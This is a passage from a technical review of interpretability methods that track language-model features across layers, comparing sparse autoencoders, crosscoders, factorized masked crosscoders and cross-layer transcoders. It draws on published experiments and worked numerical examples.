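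A multi-layer SAE has one decoder direction per feature, so it can only track a feature whose direction stays roughly the same across layers. Suppose a feature stays active on the same tokens but its direction turns by 30 degrees at each layer. The component along the original direction falls to 87% after one layer, 50% after two and zero after three. The shared dictionary would lose the feature or record it as several short-lived ones. Separate SAEs can learn the new direction at each layer, and the Pearson correlation between their activations for the feature could stay close to 1. Balcells and colleagues tried decoder cosine similarity early on but dropped it, partly because they suspected that directions might change in this way.

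Lawson and colleagues found that an SAE trained on one layer transfers poorly to adjacent layers. In the six-layer Pythia-70m, single-layer SAEs left 7 to 14% of the variance unexplained on the layer they were trained on, but 30 to 47% on an adjacent layer. Either changes in feature directions or the appearance of new features could cause this.

They tested the role of direction by applying a tuned lens, a learned transformation for each layer that brings its vectors closer to the final layer's coordinates. If drift were the main reason features look short-lived, correcting for it should make them last longer. The heatmaps showed a modest increase in activity over several layers. $R_{\text{token}}$ also rose, but $R_{\text{pooled}}$ fell, and a smaller pooled variance raises $R_{\text{token}}$ by itself. The tuned lens is also an imperfect correction, because it is trained to predict the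 model's output, not to line up features.

Lawson and colleagues also checked the shared dictionary for near-copies, which would be expected if the SAE had learned a slightly different version of a feature for each layer. They found few pairs of features with high cosine similarity. This is evidence against features often changing direction slightly between layers, but the check would miss a feature that turned by 80 degrees, because its two versions would have low cosine similarity.

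Another possible reason, besides drift, is that the multi-layer SAE keeps only 32 features per vector, after rescaling the vectors to a standard size. As the stream grows, rescaling shrinks an unchanged component, which can then drop out of the top 32 while remaining in the stream. Pearson correlation ignores scale, so this shrinking wouldn't lower it as long as the next layer's SAE still detected the feature.

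The disagreement may also be smaller than it appears. If half of the features at each layer have no counterpart in the layer before, then chains of features passed from layer to layer last two layers on average, ignoring branches. Some chains, like the one for "panic", last much longer, so many others must last only one layer. Balcells and colleagues' figures are therefore compatible with most features being short-lived, even when their directions are allowed to change between layers.

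A later shared-dictionary method can't settle the question because it encodes only one layer per input. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) use a small router that sums the vectors from several layers, picks one layer, and passes only that layer's vector to a shared SAE. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, this RouteSAE found 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs. But choosing the layer at random sometimes yielded even more, so at least part of the gain seems to come from training on several layers rather than from finding the layer where each feature is strongest.

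The more relevant evidence is a plot of two features in Pythia-160m. A feature for visual media terms is strongest in the early layers and weakens gradually, while one for expressions of time strengthens with depth. Two selected examples can't show what is typical, but a feature that weakens gradually has no definite last layer, so its measured lifespan depends on the chosen cutoff.

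## Crosscoders: one set of features for many layers

A multi-layer SAE needs no matching step but loses track of a feature whose direction changes. Separate SAEs can follow the change, but they require a chosen threshold for deciding which features match. Lindsey and colleagues introduced a compromise, the crosscoder, in a 2024 note. It keeps one list of features for all layers but gives each feature its own decoder direction at every layer. A feature therefore has a strength at each layer instead of a first and a last layer, which suits features that fade gradually. The evidence in the note is preliminary, and Lindsey and colleagues compare it to results presented at a lab meeting.

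### One activation, many directions

For each token, a crosscoder receives the residual-stream vectors of all the layers it covers. Every layer has its own encoder weights, and the crosscoder sums their outputs to get the feature activations:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,h_\ell(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell(x) = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\,a(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

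Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}$, written $d_i^{\ell}$ below, is the decoder direction of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$. The layers share only the activations $a(x)$, so a feature can have different decoder directions at layers 3 and 12, but on any given token it has one activation for both.

This is a form of the same-activity test, stricter in one respect than the multi-layer SAE. If $d_i^{\ell}$ has length 2 at layer 3 and length 1 at layer 12, the feature contributes twice as much at layer 3 as at layer 12 on every token where it is active. A feature that is active at different depths in different contexts, like the hypothetical one for "panic", would need at least two crosscoder features, whereas a multi-layer SAE could represent it with one.

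Training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert h_\ell - \hat{h}_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i(x) \sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second keeps the activations sparse by penalizing each active feature by its activation times the total length of its decoder directions, scaled by $\lambda$. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 and decoder lengths of 1, 1 and 0.5 at three layers, its penalty before scaling by $\lambda$ is 2 × 2.5 = 5. Three separate SAEs that each had a copy of the feature, with the same activation and lengths, would have the same total penalty, 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

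Merging the copies therefore does not reduce the penalty, and the crosscoder's loss can be compared directly with the summed loss of separate SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues considered an alternative that treats all of a feature's decoder directions as one long vector. In the example, that vector has length $\sqrt{1 + 1 + 0.25} = 1.5$, so the penalty would fall to 3. This alternative lowers the penalty for features that span many layers. They used the version without this reduction in all their experiments, so the features they found that persist across many layers did not result from a penalty that favours them.

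The version above is called acausal because a feature can read from layers later than those it reconstructs. In a weakly causal crosscoder, each feature reads from only one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. Barez and colleagues present both kinds in their survey and describe crosscoders as a way to remove duplicate features.

### Against eighteen separate SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They rescaled each layer's vectors separately so that every layer would count about equally in the loss. They used the same sparsity penalty for both methods and searched for the best number of features for each training budget.

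The methods can be compared in three ways, with different results. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. If the total is 18,000, for example, each SAE has 1,000 features for its layer, while the crosscoder can use any of its 18,000 at any layer. If the layers had nothing in common, the crosscoder would have to divide its features between them and would gain nothing. Its lower loss is therefore good evidence that a lot of linearly correlated structure recurs across layers.

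For the same training compute, the SAEs did better. Training a crosscoder with $F$ features takes about as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ features each. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

The third comparison counts how many features are active over the whole model for a given reconstruction error. The crosscoder had a large advantage, because a feature that spans all 18 layers counts once in the crosscoder and 18 times in the SAEs. Some of this advantage comes from the counting rule. But merging the copies would have raised the error if they hadn't been active together, so the result is also evidence that the model's layers share features. Lindsey and colleagues note that clustering SAE features with similar activity after training could in principle reduce the count in the same way. The randomness of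 SAE training may make this difficult in practice.

Like the layer-skipping test, these results measure redundancy, not whether later layers use the recurring features.

Lindsey and colleagues also tried to save compute by restricting each feature to a window of adjacent layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss improved roughly linearly. If most features had lasted about five layers, widening the window beyond five should have helped much less. The steady improvement suggests that features vary widely in how many layers they span.

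That seems hard to reconcile with Balcells and colleagues' finding that more than half of the features in GPT-2 small appear or disappear at each layer. However, the two results come from different models and use different criteria for counting features as the same. Balcells and colleagues required a correlation of 0.95. A crosscoder has no explicit threshold and can represent two imperfectly correlated patterns as either one feature or two. Merging them raises the reconstruction error, while keeping them separate takes up an extra place in the dictionary. A crosscoder with more features has room for more separate versions, so the share of features that appear long-lived probably depends on the size of the dictionary.

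Shared features can also describe some layers badly even when the average loss is low. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) trained an acausal crosscoder on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, and put its reconstructions back into the model one layer at a time. A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means that it does no better than with every feature set to zero. The score fell from above 0.9 in the first layer to 0.13 in the last, so the features left most of the last layer's effect on the output unexplained. This dictionary had only 1,536 features for 17 places in the model, and a larger one might do better.

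### Crosscoders for larger models

The largest public set of crosscoders comes from Google. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released weakly causal crosscoders for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Training a single crosscoder on all layers would have taken a lot of compute, so each crosscoder covers four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

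To save more compute, McDougall and colleagues initialized each crosscoder from SAEs they had already trained on the four layers. They first tried simply joining parts of the four dictionaries, but this produced redundant features that represented more or less the same concept at different layers. They then went through the layers in order, and each time they selected a feature, they excluded the most similar features in the later SAEs. They measured similarity by the inner product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder weights. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the four layers are 16, 31, 40 and 53, so any duplicates there were at least nine layers apart. They don't report how many duplicates they found, but there were enough to make them change the method.

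During training, the crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly close to the SAE directions they started from. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that single-layer features are good approximations of what a crosscoder needs to learn. It could also mean that training tends to end near its starting point, and training a crosscoder from a random start would help distinguish these explanations. They still list it as an open problem whether there are persistent features that can be matched between adjacent layers, and how multi-layer dictionaries might help to find out.

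### Peaks, spans and drift

Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder lengths of 50 randomly chosen features across the 18 layers to see how long the features last. Most are strongest at one layer and weaken on both sides of it. The drop is sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many features keep a substantial length in most or all layers.

A feature's decoder vector can get gradually shorter after its peak even if the model isn't removing the feature. Each layer's vectors were rescaled before training, so the decoder vector of an unchanged component shrinks as the residual stream grows. This growth can't explain a sudden drop in length or the rise before the peak.

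Decoder directions give more information about what the layers do. Lindsey and colleagues chose three features to show the range. One feature's direction changes over about the same number of layers as its strength does. Another's direction is fairly stable wherever the feature is strong. The third, mentioned earlier, persists throughout the model while its direction changes rapidly. In a random sample of 36 features, most directions were much more stable than chance would predict, but they drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature remained strong.

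They conclude from this that the features "are not simply passively relayed via residual connections". A feature that the model only carried along would keep its direction, even if a layer's vectors were rescaled, because rescaling changes only their length. A change in direction therefore suggests that a later block has written something.

The drift between layers is probably real and not caused by the crosscoder, even though nothing forces a feature's separate decoder directions to agree. In another experiment in the note, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the same layer of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Each feature again had separate decoder directions, one for each model. The directions of shared features were highly aligned in almost all cases, with a few thousand exceptions,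 so a crosscoder can learn matching directions when the underlying vectors match.

A feature's old direction can remain in the residual stream even when its decoder direction drifts. Suppose layer 5 represents a feature with a unit vector $u$, and layer 6 adds a perpendicular unit vector $w$ on the same tokens. The crosscoder's decoder direction then turns 45 degrees, from $u$ at layer 5 to $u + w$ at layer 6. But layer 6 has passed $u$ along unchanged, so a later block that reads along $u$ will still pick up the feature.

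Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP block and on the output that the block adds to the stream. The crosscoder computed its features only from the stream before the block, but used them to reconstruct both. The features fell into three distinct groups: those present only before the block, only in its output, and in both. For features present in both, the direction in the stream and the direction in the output were positively correlated on average, but the correlation was low and varied a lot between features.

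The features found only in the output are presumably new. One is active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional", and gets its input from features that are each active on one such word in particular contexts. Lindsey and colleagues base their suggestion that MLP blocks cause drift on the third group. The model adds the block's output to the stream, so the stream then contains both the old vector and the new one, as with $u$ and $w$. The experiment doesn't show which of these vectors later layers read.

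### Cross-layer superposition

A feature can also appear at several layers because those layers build it together. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. It resembles ordinary superposition, in which a model represents a feature with a combination of neurons that also help represent other features, except that the neurons are in different layers instead of one. This is plausible because every block adds its output to the same residual stream. If a computation needs only one step and the model has more layers than it needs, two adjacent layers can each do part of the computation, almost as if they ran in parallel.

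Consider three ways in which a "French" feature could come to have length 1 after layer 6:

| | Written by layer 5 | Written by layer 6 | Left after layer 6 if one removes layer 5's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.0 | Nothing | 0 |
| Amplification | 0.6 | 0.4, computed from layer 5's output | 0 |
| Cross-layer superposition | 0.6 | 0.4, computed from earlier features | 0.4 |

In simple persistence, the feature's decoder vector has the same length after both layers. In both amplification and cross-layer superposition, its length is 0.6 and then 1.0, so a plot of decoder lengths can't distinguish them. They differ causally, because layer 6 depends on what layer 5 wrote in amplification but computes its share independently in cross-layer superposition. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual rise of many features fits either explanation, and that deciding between them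 would require tracing the circuits.

An acausal crosscoder can also detect a feature from layer 12 and use it to help reconstruct layer 3. If the tokens on which the feature is active also have something else in common at layer 3, such as being the same word, the feature may get a decoder direction there even though the model hasn't computed it yet. The sparsity penalty discourages this, but a small dictionary may have no better feature available. So when a crosscoder feature spans ten layers, we know that one pattern of activity helps to reconstruct all ten, but not whether the model computed the feature at the first of them. Of the possible explanations for such a span, only simple persistence and amplification would create the chains of self-connections that clutter circuit diagrams.

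### Which layers activate a feature

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers, and that decoder lengths hide the failure. They compare two measures. For a crosscoder on $L$ layers, the norm coherence of feature $i$ is

$$c_i^{\mathrm{n}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert}{\max_{\ell} \lVert d_i^{\ell} \rVert}.$$

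It is 1 if the feature has a decoder direction at only one layer, and $L$ if its decoder directions have the same length at all of them. Functional coherence uses the same ratio but replaces the decoder length with a sensitivity $S_i^{\ell}$. To find the sensitivity, they set layer $\ell$'s vector to zero at the crosscoder's input, leave the other layers alone and measure how much the feature's activation changes as a fraction of its original value. Averaging over many tokens gives $S_i^{\ell}$, and

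$$c_i^{\mathrm{f}} = \frac{\sum_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}{\max_{\ell} S_i^{\ell}}.$$

If a feature has sensitivities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 across four layers, its functional coherence is 1.2/0.9, or about 1.33, which means it depends mainly on one layer. If all four sensitivities were equal, its functional coherence would be 4.

They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight adjacent middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. On average, 64 features were active per token. For the standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, but average functional coherence was about 2. They conclude that a typical feature's activation comes from one or two layers even though its decoder directions are about equally long at all eight.

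A functional coherence of 2 doesn't necessarily mean that a feature depends on two layers. Sensitivities of 0.7 at one layer and 0.1 at each of the seven others also give 2. The ratio ignores the overall level of sensitivity too. Eight sensitivities of 0.01 and eight of 0.9 both give 8, although removing any one layer barely changes the first feature and nearly eliminates the second.

The training setup may partly explain the high norm coherence. Demou and colleagues cite the Anthropic note for the finding that decoder lengths are spread roughly evenly across layers, but in the note most features peak at one layer and fade. The note covered a whole model, where features have more room to fade than over eight adjacent layers. It also penalized each feature's decoder length at every layer. Demou and colleagues instead control sparsity by limiting the number of active features, so an active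 feature can write to all eight layers without extra penalty. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods, warns of the opposite error, in which decoder lengths make a feature look more specific to one condition than it is. Decoder lengths therefore seem able to either overstate or understate how widely a feature is shared.

More basically, a crosscoder feature can have low functional coherence and still be a good description of a persistent feature. Norm coherence describes what a feature writes, while functional coherence describes what the encoder reads to activate it. If a feature persists unchanged through eight layers, the encoder can detect it at any one of them and the decoder can reconstruct it at all eight, which would give a norm coherence near 8 and a functional coherence near 1. Every feature of a weakly causal crosscoder has a functional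 coherence of 1, because the encoder reads only one layer, yet Lindsey and colleagues found that design promising for studying circuits.

Low functional coherence is also compatible with cross-layer superposition in the residual stream. After the last contributing layer, the stream contains the sum of all the contributions, so the encoder could read the complete feature there. Functional coherence measures how a crosscoder gets its information, which may be weak evidence of how the model computed that information.

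### Tying the layers together

Demou and colleagues attribute the low functional coherence to two properties of the standard crosscoder. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder weights, with no link between layers, and nothing in the loss discourages a feature from relying on a single layer. Their alternative, the factorized masked crosscoder (fmxcoder), changes both properties.

The first change is a factorisation of the weights. If the encoder matrices of all layers are stacked, they form a three-dimensional array whose entry $E_{j,i,\ell}$ connects coordinate $j$ of the stream at layer $\ell$ to feature $i$. A standard crosscoder learns every entry separately. An fmxcoder computes each entry from three smaller matrices:

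$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}(A_j\,B_i\,C_\ell).$$

$A_j$ belongs to the coordinate, $B_i$ to the feature and $C_\ell$ to the layer. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For Gemma 2 2B, the three matrices measure 12 × 545, 545 × 32 and 32 × 12. A standard crosscoder has about 38 million encoder weights for each layer of this model. In the fmxcoder, only the 384 numbers in $C_\ell$ are specific to a layer, and all layers share the rest. The two crosscoders have about the same total number of weights. The fmxcoder's decoder has the same structure as its encoder but uses its own matrices.

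When training adjusts a feature's matrix $B_i$, the feature changes at every layer at once. The factorisation also assumes that if two layers have similar matrices $C_\ell$, every feature will tend to have similar directions in both. That may be realistic for adjacent layers, but it makes an fmxcoder a less neutral way to measure how far individual features drift than a standard crosscoder.

The second change is layer masking, which sets each layer's vector to zero at the encoder's input with probability $p$ during training, independently for each token and layer. The fmxcoder still has to reconstruct all eight original vectors. With $p = 0.05$, about a third of the training examples have at least one layer masked, since $1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$. If the encoder relies on one layer to detect a feature, it will get that feature's activation wrong whenever that layer is masked, so training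 favours features that the encoder can detect from several layers.

Demou and colleagues measured reconstruction error and ran a probing test on six classification tasks, including identifying the language of parliamentary speeches, the topic of news articles and the sentiment of product reviews. For each task, they selected the single feature that best separated the classes on training data, then scored it on new data with F1, which combines the share of the feature's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects.

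| Model | Measure | SAE | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, $p = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Squared error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | Probing F1 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Squared error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | Probing F1 | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Squared error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | Probing F1 | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
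| Gemma 2 2B | Squared error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| | Probing F1 | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder has a higher reconstruction error than the SAE on every model. This is expected, because the crosscoder has to describe eight layers with a single set of active features, while the SAE describes only one. Even so, the fmxcoders' error is as low as the SAE's or lower on three of the four models, with Gemma the exception.

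On a balanced two-class task, a rule that labels everything positive has an F1 of 66.7. If the probing tasks were balanced, the average SAE feature would do no better than that rule, and the standard crosscoder would do much worse on three models. The fmxcoders have a large advantage whether or not the tasks were balanced. Standard crosscoders can still be useful for other purposes despite their poor probing scores. In Kaneko and colleagues' comparison, they steered sentiment and truthfulness better than separate SAEs did on all eight models.

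### Cross-layer dependence and feature quality

Demou and colleagues also claim that features with high functional coherence detect concepts, while features that depend on one layer detect surface patterns. If they are right, dependence on several layers would be a sign of a better feature.

Ten example features from the masked fmxcoder on Gemma come from the two ends of the functional coherence range. The five with high functional coherence, from 6.7 to 7.1, respond to verbs of advocacy, words expressing negative feelings, US states and cities, words for companions, and supernatural beings. The five with a functional coherence of 1.0 respond to digits, code punctuation, characters in colour codes, fragments of words, and closing brackets. Norm coherence ranges only from 5.5 to 7.4 across all ten, so it separates the two groups much less clearly.

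The striking contrast doesn't show that reading several layers makes a feature more meaningful. Functional coherence may instead be high because the feature is hard to detect at a single layer. An encoder can recognise a digit from the token's identity, which may be easy to read at one layer. A concept such as advocacy is probably fainter at any one layer, so an encoder that reads several can detect it more reliably.

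For a larger comparison, GPT-4o-mini received the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, with up to two short passages of context, and scored how far the tokens share a meaning and how far they share a surface form. A feature counted as semantic if it scored above 0.7 for meaning and below 0.3 for form, and as surface if it scored above 0.7 for form and below 0.3 for meaning. On three of the four models, most features of the standard crosscoders fit neither category.

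| Model | Crosscoder, semantic | Crosscoder, surface | fmxcoder ($p = 0.05$), semantic | fmxcoder ($p = 0.05$), surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The number of semantic features rises by a factor of 3 to 13. On GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M, the number of surface features also rises by thousands, so part of the change is that more features have a clear pattern of any kind. The composition changes much more on Gemma, where semantic features go from 6% to 44% of labeled features.

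Demou and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini is not always reliable at telling meaning from form, because words with the same grammatical role often have similar meanings too. The prompt may also have made the distinction look clearer. Its sample answers are US states and negative-emotion words for meaning, and digits and closing braces for form. All four categories also appear in the ten examples.

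These counts compare a standard crosscoder with an fmxcoder that has both changes, so they can't show which change helped. Demou and colleagues report the coherence and probing results with and without masking, which makes it possible to separate the effects. On Pythia-410M, functional coherence stayed at about 2 with either factorisation or masking alone, and rose to about 4 with both. Demou and colleagues suggest that a standard crosscoder has no easy way to extend a feature to new layers in response to masking, whereas the shared weights of an fmxcoder do this automatically. Some increase is to be expected, because masking trains the encoder to handle the same kind of deletion that is used to measure functional coherence. But masking doesn't guarantee an increase, since it didn't raise the coherence of the standard crosscoder.

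The unmasked fmxcoders had better probing scores than the masked ones on all four models, which suggests that dependence on several layers does not make features better. On Gemma, F1 was 81.9 without masking and 73.0 with it. Masking also brought the activations for positive and negative examples closer together, reducing the average distance between them on Gemma to about a fifth of its unmasked value. In a sweep on Pythia-410M, raising $p$ from 0 to 0.1 steadily increased functional coherence while F1 fell by up to 14 points. Shrinking the factor matrices also reduced F1 but left functional coherence almost unchanged.

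Each result in the main comparison comes from a single training run, so a gap of a few points on one model could be chance. The direction of the effect is less likely to be chance, because masking again lowered F1 on all four models, by 5 to 14 points, when Demou and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler factorisation. The gain in probing therefore seems to come from sharing weights between layers, and forcing features to depend on several layers reduces that gain.

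Masking might produce features that are useful in ways the six probing tasks don't measure, since those tasks favour a single feature that matches a predefined category. GPT-4o-mini's labels could test this if the unmasked fmxcoders' features were labelled too. If masking increased the number of semantic features beyond what factorisation alone achieves, there would be a trade-off between interpretability and probing performance. Otherwise, there would be little reason to use functional coherence as a measure of feature quality.

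## Removing relayed features from circuit diagrams

A circuit diagram shows how a model gets from a prompt to an output. Its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how much each feature contributes to the activation of later ones. Repetition adds more clutter to a diagram than to a list of features, because every copy needs its own node and an arrow from the previous copy.

In the crosscoder note's hypothetical example, separate SAEs turn three features into 13 nodes connected by 14 arrows. Only four arrows show the model computing the third feature from the other two. The other ten connect a feature to its copy in the next layer, a case where, as Lindsey and colleagues put it, "a feature causes itself". With one node per feature, the diagram would need only three nodes and two arrows.

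Lindsey and colleagues suggest a way to remove relayed features from circuit diagrams. Suppose a layer 10 feature depends on what a layer 1 feature contributes to the residual stream at layer 10. With one dictionary for all layers, a researcher can "hop back" and credit the layer 1 feature directly, without tracing through eight intermediate copies. They warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from what happens in the model.

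### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned this idea into a full method at Anthropic. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so their features can stand in for the block's computation. A per-layer transcoder does this for a single block. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one:

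$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the block's output $y^{\ell}$. As in a crosscoder, a feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder vector for each block it writes to.

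To draw a diagram for a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLP blocks with the CLT and add back whatever it failed to reconstruct, as error nodes. The outputs on that prompt then match the model's exactly. They also freeze two things at the values they had on the prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others, and the scaling factors used in normalisation. After that, everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear, so contributions simply add up. The arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

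$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; w_t,$$

where $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector of $s$ for block $\ell$, and $w_t$ holds the encoder weights of $t$. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ describes how the residual connections and frozen attention carry a vector from block $\ell$ to the place where $t$ reads. If the vector only stays in the stream at the same token, $J_{\ell \to t}$ is the identity.

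For example, suppose $s$ has an activation of 2 and writes to three blocks before $t$ reads the stream. If the inner products of its decoder vectors for those blocks with $w_t$ are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the diagram shows one arrow with a weight of 2 × (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 1.2, which combines the contributions of all three blocks.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the diagram shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. On prompts where the reason is the interesting part, such as multiple-choice questions, Ameisen and colleagues found that the diagrams missed how the model picked its answer. Diagrams made with per-layer transcoders have the same limitation.

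### Seven steps of Copenhagen

The simplification is clearest for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model should complete with "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the diagram contains a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapses them all into features at layer 1.

These repeated nodes differ from the copies in the 13-node example because an SAE on the residual stream describes everything in the stream, including what earlier layers wrote, while a transcoder describes only what an MLP block adds. If a block adds nothing about Copenhagen, its transcoder needs no Copenhagen feature, and a later feature can read the existing vector directly from the stream. Per-layer transcoders therefore already avoid copies of information that the model only carries forward. If the transcoders are accurate, seven Copenhagen features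 in a row mean that MLP blocks repeatedly added Copenhagen information to the stream.

Ameisen and colleagues call this amplification and connect it to the growth of the residual stream, which they also observe in their 18-layer research model. As the stream grows, later blocks have to write Copenhagen again to keep its share from shrinking.

Merging copies of an SAE feature mostly removes redundant nodes from the diagram, but merging an amplification chain removes computation that the model performs. The justification is that this computation is repetitive and researchers rarely want to know about it. Ameisen and colleagues add a practical reason. If a per-layer dictionary lacks the Copenhagen feature at one layer, the chain breaks there and the researcher can't trace the rest of it back to the prompt.

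### How much simpler the diagrams are

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with per-layer transcoders on the 18-layer model, using 10 million features in total for each.

| | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt rather than to error nodes.

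Most of the gap in replacement score seems to come from the CLT's shorter paths, so the gap is weaker evidence than it appears that the CLT explains more of the model. If each step keeps the share of influence given by the completeness score, a path of 2.3 steps keeps $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ of the influence, and a path of 3.7 steps keeps $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both values are close to the measured scores. This rough calculation suggests that a method can raise its replacement score by skipping steps, even if the model does not skip them.

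The CLT had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% and averaged 88 active features per token. When it replaced the MLP blocks without error correction, its most likely next token matched the model's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues chose prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate would probably be higher on ordinary text. They report that per-layer transcoders matched less often.

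Some of the simplicity also comes from counting each feature as one node, regardless of its size. An early CLT feature has a decoder vector for nearly every block in the model, while a per-layer feature has one. A diagram with fewer nodes is easier to read, but each node may represent many more parameters. For this reason, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, count sparsity in three ways when they compare transcoders with their own method, including one that counts all the parameters in use.

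### When a shortcut hides a step

In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer diagram shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The CLT diagram doesn't show this loop. If the model really works this way, suppressing Denmark in the middle layers should also weaken Copenhagen in the later ones, which a reader of the CLT diagram would have no reason to expect. Ameisen and colleagues call the CLT "mechanistically unfaithful" here, to the extent that the loop exists in the underlying model.

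A CLT can also skip a step that computes something new. Suppose block 3 reads "Copenhagen" and writes "Denmark", and block 6 reads "Denmark" and writes "krone". A CLT feature for Copenhagen at layer 3 could write "Denmark" to block 3's output and "krone" directly to block 6's output. The CLT could reconstruct both blocks' outputs perfectly on ordinary text about Copenhagen, but the diagram would have an arrow from Copenhagen to krone and none from Denmark to krone. Deleting Denmark between the two blocks would stop the model from writing "krone", but the diagram implies that it wouldn't.

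The training objective makes this shortcut attractive. Ameisen and colleagues use the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\left(c\,\lVert d_i^{\,\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants and $d_i^{\,\ell}$ now stands for all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ of layer $\ell$, joined into one long vector. In the krone example, let every activation and every decoder vector have size 1. The two-step explanation needs two features with a decoder length of 1 each. The shortcut needs one feature whose joined decoder has length $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so the shortcut can cost little more than half as much.

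The 2024 crosscoder experiments avoided this discount because their penalty summed the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors across layers. A feature that spans many layers is therefore weaker evidence of persistence in a CLT than in those crosscoders.

The shortcut needs a separate feature for every Danish city, whereas the two-step explanation can reuse one feature for Denmark. This is a real disadvantage in a small dictionary, but it matters less in a large one because the penalty applies to the features active on a token rather than to the size of the dictionary.

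*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) provides indirect evidence of how CLTs use this freedom. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model, with exactly 360 active features per token, whose distribution across layers was learned during training. An even split would be 10 per layer. Layer 3 had 13.8, even though its output is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the surplus in the early layers to how little it takes to let an early feature write to all later blocks. Earlier features also reconstruct part of the last layers' outputs.

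Most of the layers from 10 to 22 got 12 to 14 features each, with the peak at layer 16, roughly where reconstruction is hardest, so the features did not collapse into the first few layers. The uneven split alone doesn't show that CLTs skip steps, because late blocks may compute little that is new. The comparison includes only CLTs, so it has no per-layer baseline to separate the two explanations.

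### Testing the diagrams against the model

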